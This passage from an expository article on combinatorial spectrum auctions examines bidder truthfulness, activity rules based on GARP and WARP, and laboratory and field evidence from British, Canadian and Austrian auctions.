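The first assumption means that a bidder can gain only by raising the total value of the chosen allocation, and the second means that truthful answers already maximize that total. If truthful answers did not lead the auctioneer to the best allocation, a bidder could gain by telling a lie that did.

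To make the first assumption nearly true, the 2019 design uses three of every four value queries to find good allocations with one bidder left out, so the model of that bidder has no direct influence on those queries. *Prices, Bids, Values* extends the theorem to MLHCA's value queries, but not to the demand queries before them. MLHCA found an efficient allocation in all 50 test auctions in each of two settings and in 49 of 50 in a third. In the Canadian setting, its average efficiency loss was 4.81 percent, so the second assumption fails in the test that most resembles a real auction.

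Soumalias and colleagues propose the full-consistency rule for demand queries, which works whether prices rise or fall. They also prove that if no valuation fits all of a bidder's answers, including her value answers, no network can bring the penalty to zero. For example, the bidder who chose A at (3, 3) and B at (6, 3) would contradict those choices if she later reported values of 12 for A and 6 for B. But a positive penalty doesn't prove that she contradicted herself, because training may have stopped short of the best fit. For demand answers, the bidding graph gives an exact test. Neither method detects false answers that all fit one valuation.

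The remaining argument for expecting truthful answers is that lying profitably would be hard. The designers of the 2019 auction argue that a bidder would need almost complete information about her rivals to do so, and that she can volunteer true information if she thinks the auctioneer has overlooked a good allocation. They also simulated a bidder who knew more than she would in a real auction. She tried various lies against truthful rivals, and none raised her profit. *Fourier Analysis-based Iterative Combinatorial Auctions* (2020) notes that the designers had given a simple example of a possible manipulation, and that their experiment doesn't rule out more sophisticated ones.

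## What bidders did in experiments and spectrum auctions

In a laboratory auction, the experimenter assigns the bidders' values and can compare every bid with them. Bichler, Shabalin and Wolf (2012), in *Efficiency, Auctioneer Revenue, and Bidding Behavior in the Combinatorial Clock Auction*, used this to compare the CCA with the simultaneous multi-round auction (SMRA), which governments had used to sell spectrum for more than 15 years. An SMRA offers all the licences at once. Bidders face the exposure problem because they bid on licences individually, and each licence has its own standing high bidder after every round.

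### Eight bids out of 2,400

The experiment had a small setting modelled on sales of 2.6 GHz spectrum and a larger one with 24 blocks in four bands. In the larger setting, each of four bidders could bid on up to 2,400 packages, and synergies between blocks reached 80 percent. The CCA followed the rules regulators used at the time, with eligibility points in the clock rounds and revealed-preference caps on final bids, so the experiment did not test the full-consistency rule.

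The CCA did worse than the simpler SMRA. In the larger setting, it achieved 89.3 percent of the highest possible value on average, compared with 98.5 percent for the SMRA. In the small setting it was no more efficient, and it raised less revenue in both settings. Some blocks went unsold even though bidders wanted them.

The main cause was that bidders bid on so few packages. In the larger setting, each bidder submitted 8.3 final bids on average. A CCA treats a package without a bid as worth nothing to the bidder, whereas in an SMRA the bids on single licences add up, so the auctioneer has an estimate for every combination.

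The bids people did submit were at or slightly below their values, and bidders had time to submit more. They chose packages by rules of thumb, such as picking those with the largest synergies. Bichler and colleagues suggest that they were satisficing, or that they hadn't fully understood how core payments work. In a second version of the experiment, teams of two learned about known tactics and equilibrium strategies two weeks in advance. Their bidding in the CCA did not differ significantly from that of unprepared bidders, but in the SMRA the prepared teams earned significantly more.

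### Consistent bids that contradicted the truth

Kroemer, Bichler and Goetzendorff (2015), in *(Un)expected Bidder Behavior in Spectrum Auctions*, reanalyzed the 64 bidding records from the larger setting to measure how far each was from straightforward bidding. They used a version of Afriat's index for quasi-linear bidders. To compute it, they divided the loss around each negative cycle in the bidding graph by the total amount bid for the packages in that cycle, then subtracted the largest of these ratios from 1.

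Suppose a bidder asks for A when A costs 10 and B costs 50, then for B when A costs 30 and B costs 80. The cycle has length 40 − 50 = −10 and her two bids total 10 + 80 = 90, so her index is 1 − 10/90, or about 0.89, compared with 1 for a rationalisable record.

| Bids included | Median index |
|---|---|
| Clock bids | 1.000 |
| Clock bids and final bids | 0.938 |
| Clock bids and true values for all packages | 0.816 |

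The typical bidder's clock bids were consistent with one another but not with her true values. Kroemer and colleagues give the example of a bidder who values three packages, of four, three and two items, at 100 each. She should always bid on the smallest package because it is the cheapest. Instead she starts with the largest and moves to smaller ones as prices rise. Values of 85, 75 and 55 would explain her choices, so no test of her bids can detect this inconsistency with her true values.

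These clock bids capped what bidders could bid in the final sealed round. For 57.2 percent of the final bids submitted, the cap was below the bidder's true value for the package, so she could not have bid truthfully.

To estimate the loss, Kroemer and colleagues simulated the auctions twice, once with straightforward clock bids and once with the clock bids people actually made. In both cases, simulated bidders then raised their bids on their clock packages to their true values and added truthful bids on a number of other packages. The simulations used the activity rule from Canada's 2014 auction, a hybrid of points and pairwise comparisons. When the rule prevented a bidder from bidding her true value, she bid the maximum allowed. Efficiency and revenue are percentages of the highest possible value.

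| Added packages per bidder | Efficiency, straightforward clock | Efficiency, actual clock bids | Revenue, straightforward clock | Revenue, actual clock bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No final bids at all | 95.3 | 86.3 | 40.5 | 37.2 |
| 10 | 97.5 | 92.5 | 64.8 | 54.4 |
| 50 | 99.1 | 95.1 | 68.5 | 60.0 |
| All | 100 | 95.0 | 75.7 | 71.4 |

Even when bidders reported on every package, the auction lost 5 percent of the possible value, and only the clock bids can explain that loss. Missing bids mattered most for revenue. Human bidders generated revenue of 41 percent, about as much as simulated straightforward bidders who made no final bids.

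Kroemer and colleagues write that a rule based on GARP would avoid the problems caused by inconsistent clock bids. Their measurements suggest it would have helped less than this implies. The median index was 1.000, so at least half of the clock records already satisfied the full-consistency rule or came within rounding error of it. The rule would have accepted bids like those in the three-package example, and the caps would still have blocked honest final bids.

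They also have doubts about strict rules in practice. With dozens of licences, people would probably need software to bid straightforwardly. If the software did the bidding, the clock rounds would become a sealed-bid stage, followed by another sealed-bid stage.

### Britain in 2008 and 2013

The British regulator Ofcom was the first to publish all the bids from a CCA. Its auctions limited clock bids by eligibility points.

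In 2008 Ofcom sold 17 licences in the L-band, a range of frequencies around 1.5 GHz. Each bidder submitted between zero and 15 final bids. One bidder won all the licences with a bid of £20 million and paid £8.334 million, the most that the other bidders had together offered. In another 2008 auction, of 27 licences between 10 and 40 GHz, all but one bidder made their highest final bid on their last clock package or part of it.

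The 2013 auction was much larger, with seven bidders competing over 52 clock rounds for 28 licences in the 800 MHz and 2.6 GHz bands. The biggest companies could bid on 750 packages. On average, bidders asked for 7.7 different packages in the clock rounds and submitted 39.6 final bids.

| Bidder | Index, clock bids | Index, all bids | Final bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vodafone | 0.946 | 0.946 | 94 |
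| Niche | 0.995 | 0.814 | 89 |
| Everything Everywhere | 0.811 | 0.811 | 48 |
| Hutchison | 0.988 | 0.845 | 17 |
| Telefónica | 1 | 0.467 | 11 |
| HKT | 1 | 0.626 | 9 |
| MLL | 1 | 0.619 | 9 |

Vodafone and Telefónica each asked for two blocks at 800 MHz throughout the clock rounds and won them. Vodafone then bid systematically on combinations that included those two blocks. Telefónica submitted 11 final bids according to Kroemer and colleagues, or six according to Levin and Skrzypacz. The imbalance matters because each company's losing bids help determine what the other pays.

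Unlike Vodafone's, Telefónica's clock bids were perfectly consistent, but Telefónica has the lowest index of all once final bids are included. It may have scored this low without changing its mind, because Kroemer and colleagues treat the difference between two final bids as an exact difference in value, and a bidder who merely leaves clock bids unchanged can fail that test.

In one of their examples, a unit of A costs 100, a unit of B costs 50, and a bidder asks for three units of B. When the price of B reaches 100, she switches to one unit of A and two of B, and the clock stops. Her clock bids are consistent, and her first choice implies that the second package is worth at most 50 more to her than the first. If she leaves her bids for the two packages at 150 and 300, however, they differ by 150, and her index falls to about 0.78. Raising the lower bid to 270 would bring it back to 1. A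 low index for all bids can therefore reflect low final bids, which theory predicts when bidders have nothing to gain by raising them.

Licences accounting for 19.3 percent of the winning eligibility points went to different bidders than they would have if the auction had ended after the clock rounds. The final round also raised revenue from £1.92 billion, based on clock bids alone, to £2.23 billion. This was still below expectations and led the National Audit Office to investigate. The winning bids totaled £5.25 billion.

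The median final bid was 92.3 percent of the highest amount allowed. The median was 98.1 percent for Vodafone and 96.5 percent for Telefónica. Kroemer and colleagues infer that these companies valued the packages more highly but had restricted themselves with their clock bids, as the people in the laboratory had. They add that spiteful bidding did not seem to be an issue. But a company that wanted its rivals to pay more would also have bid up to the limit, so bids this high are not enough to show which explanation is right.

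### Canada in 2014 and 2015

Canada had sold most of its spectrum through SMRAs, according to Industry Canada's *Licensing Framework for Mobile Broadband Services (MBS)*. It then chose a CCA for 98 licences in the 700 MHz band in 2014. The activity rule was the hybrid of eligibility points and the pairwise test, which compared a bid only with earlier rounds in which the bidder had given up points.

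A national company could bid on any of 18 packages in each of 14 regions, which allowed about 375 quadrillion combinations. Bell submitted 543 final bids, Telus 547 and Rogers 12. Levin and Skrzypacz report close to 500 each for Bell and Telus and one for Rogers. The counts may differ because some final bids only raised earlier clock bids.

*Data from Canadian 700MHz and 2500MHz spectrum auctions* (2017) analyzes the published bids and compares what the companies bid with what they paid, in millions of Canadian dollars.

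| Company | Last clock bid | Highest bid for the package it won | Payment before assignment of specific frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogers | 3,931 | 4,300 | 3,292 |
| Telus | 1,313 | 1,607 | 1,143 |
| Bell | 1,367 | 2,584 | 566 |

Rogers made few final bids and paid 62 percent of the total revenue. The bids of Bell and Telus helped set that payment, so the two companies may have submitted long lists of packages to make Rogers pay more. The bids may also have been truthful. Bell and Telus both needed coverage in the lower part of the band, and there were many ways to divide the regions between them, each of which required its own package bid. Kroemer and colleagues suggest that the two companies were trying to coordinate on packages that didn't overlap, which would be strategic but not spiteful.

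The consistency scores for this auction are uncertain because the regulator did not publish clock prices. Kroemer and colleagues reconstructed the prices from the bids with a linear program. They estimate an index of 0.871 for Bell's clock bids and 0.159 when final bids are included. The corresponding figures are 0.930 and 0.235 for Telus, and 0.977 and 0.454 for Rogers. The 2017 analysis reports 0.930 and 0.417 for Bell, and higher scores than Kroemer and colleagues found for all ten bidders. For the clock bids of SaskTel, a regional company, Kroemer and colleagues report 0.499, while the 2017 analysis reports a perfect 1.

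A likely reason is that the 2017 analysis uses the ordinary Afriat index, which allows a bidder's budget to change between rounds and is never lower than the quasi-linear index for the same bids and prices. If this is the reason, changes in spending limits could explain much of the apparent inconsistency, though errors in the reconstructed prices could too.

Some small companies bid for licences in highly contested regions where they did not operate. Kroemer and colleagues conjecture that they did so to preserve their eligibility points while keeping prices low in their own regions. The hybrid rule would have let them switch back to bidding in their own regions later.

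Canada used the same kind of rule for its 2,500 MHz auction in 2015. Eight of the 11 bidders had an index of 1 for the clock rounds. Payments were even further below bids. Bell, for example, bid C$537 million for the package it won and paid C$29 million.

### Austria in 2013

In Austria, three companies competed in a CCA for spectrum at 800, 900 and 1,800 MHz. The full-consistency rule was then only a proposal, so this auction did not test it either. The winners paid €2.01 billion. Without the final bids, they would have paid €765 million.

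The regulator did not publish the individual bids but reported that the three companies had submitted about 4,000 final bids, mostly on very large packages. Kroemer and colleagues suggest that the companies wanted to drive up one another's payments and avoid paying far more than a rival for nearly the same spectrum, as happened in Switzerland in 2012, when one company paid almost 482 million francs and another about 360 million. Such bidding leads to the prisoners' dilemma that Janssen and Karamychev describe.

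The increase from €765 million to €2.01 billion does not prove that this happened, because truthful final bids can also raise revenue substantially. In simulations based on the British auction, revenue rose from 28.1 percent of the possible value with no final bids to 62.9 percent when every bidder reported true values for all packages. That is a factor of 2.2, compared with 2.6 in Austria. The number of bids was not extraordinary by itself either. Each company could bid on up to 12,810 packages, and the three used about a tenth of their opportunities, a slightly smaller share than Vodafone used in Britain. The concentration on very large packages is better evidence of strategy, but a company for which the licences were strong complements would also value those packages highly.

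### Different motives, identical bids

None of these field records includes the companies' true values, because a telephone company's value for a package depends on forecasts and business plans that it keeps secret.

The laboratory records show that consistent bidding is weak evidence of honesty, and even spiteful bidding can satisfy GARP. Spending limits and learning can also make bids inconsistent, so inconsistency doesn't establish dishonesty.

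Four pairs of bids that Bell submitted in 2015 show how hard it is to tell why a bid was untruthful. In each pair, Bell bid slightly less for a package than for a smaller package contained in it, in one case C$535.9 million against C$536.2 million. Extra licences should not make a package less valuable, so at least one bid in each pair can't have been Bell's true value. The simplest explanation is that Bell made a mistake in preparing a long list of bids. But the activity rule, which caps bids, may also have been the cause. A larger package requires more eligibility points, so its cap can depend on more of the earlier rounds. If Bell reduced honest bids to meet their caps, the larger package could end up with the lower bid.

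NERA, a consultancy that advises bidders, drew on its work in more than ten CCAs to argue in a report for Telefónica UK that straightforward bidding is not always a company's best strategy. Telefónica had an interest in that conclusion, and NERA explained what bidders might gain from tactics but did not establish how often they use them.

Economists sometimes infer bidders' values by assuming that bidders play an equilibrium and finding the values that would have produced the observed bids. *Beyond Revenue and Welfare* (2025), a study of Canada's auction of 3,800 MHz spectrum, explains why this is difficult for large spectrum sales. Bidders plan over many rounds and compete for hundreds of licences at once, and their values depend on the combination they win, so equilibrium strategies are intractable to compute. Even if they could be computed, the analyst would have to choose among the many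 equilibria of a CCA, and the same bids would imply different values under each.

### Canada adopts a rule based on GARP

Ausubel and Baranov recommended in 2014 that future CCAs replace the pairwise test with one based on GARP. Canada did so for its 600 MHz auction. ISED's *Technical, Policy and Licensing Framework for Spectrum in the 600 MHz Band* (2018) (the department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, had taken over from Industry Canada) confirms that the 700 and 2,500 MHz auctions had used WARP, and sets out how the new test is stricter:

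- It compares a bid with the bids in every clock round since the bidder last had enough points for the package. The old test used only the rounds in which she had reduced her points.
- It checks all the relevant constraints together instead of one at a time.
- In the final sealed round, the cap on a package is never higher than under the old rule, and may be lower.

This rule still falls short of full consistency because it tests only packages that exceed a bidder's current eligibility. All other packages need only satisfy the points limit, so there may still be no valuation that fits all her clock bids. ISED's stated aim was the narrower one of limiting a bidder's ability to time her eligibility reductions to loosen the constraints on her later bids, which the old rule allowed. The new rule blocks some of these manoeuvres.

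Prospective bidders disagreed about the rule. Bell argued that it would prevent price discovery. Telus objected that bidders did not know the format and would find it harder to build software for it than for the WARP version, which two Canadian auctions had already tested. Eastlink, a regional company, preferred WARP if there had to be a CCA. Rogers and SaskTel wanted a different format but preferred the GARP version to the WARP version. ISED offered training, mock auctions and early access to the software that calculates winners and prices.

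It also kept total demand in the last clock round secret. If bidders don't know how much spectrum is unsold, they can't be sure which high final bids will lose, so making a rival pay more is riskier. Rogers replied that some bidders might already have the information they needed.

The auction opened on March 12, 2019, with 12 qualified bidders, and raised C$3.47 billion, according to ISED's *More choice, better coverage and more affordable prices for wireless consumers*. The revenue does not show whether the stricter rule made bidding more truthful, because spectrum prices also depend on the band, the competitors and ISED's decision to reserve three of the seven blocks in each area for regional companies.

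### Simpler formats after the CCA

Austria moved away from package bidding after 2013. In a consultation on its next large sale, the Austrian regulator RTR (2018) concluded that a combinatorial format might be necessary if licences had strong synergies, if it wanted to restrict the final distribution of spectrum to protect competition, or if it sold coverage obligations separately from the spectrum. It considered a simpler format suitable for a separate award without these complications. It valued tested formats with simple rules that let bidders respond to rivals and avoid unexpectedly winning nothing.

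RTR used a simple clock auction in 2019 and a hybrid of the SMRA and the clock auction in 2020. Its *Auction design options for the award of spectrum* (2022) still listed the CCA as a candidate for later sales, alongside a simple clock auction and two SMRA-clock hybrids. In December 2025, *Beyond Revenue and Welfare* named the SMRA and the CCA as examples of formats that regulators have adopted for licences with interdependent values. The SMRA dates from the 1990s and the CCA from 2008, so these examples are not evidence that regulators still choose either format for new sales.
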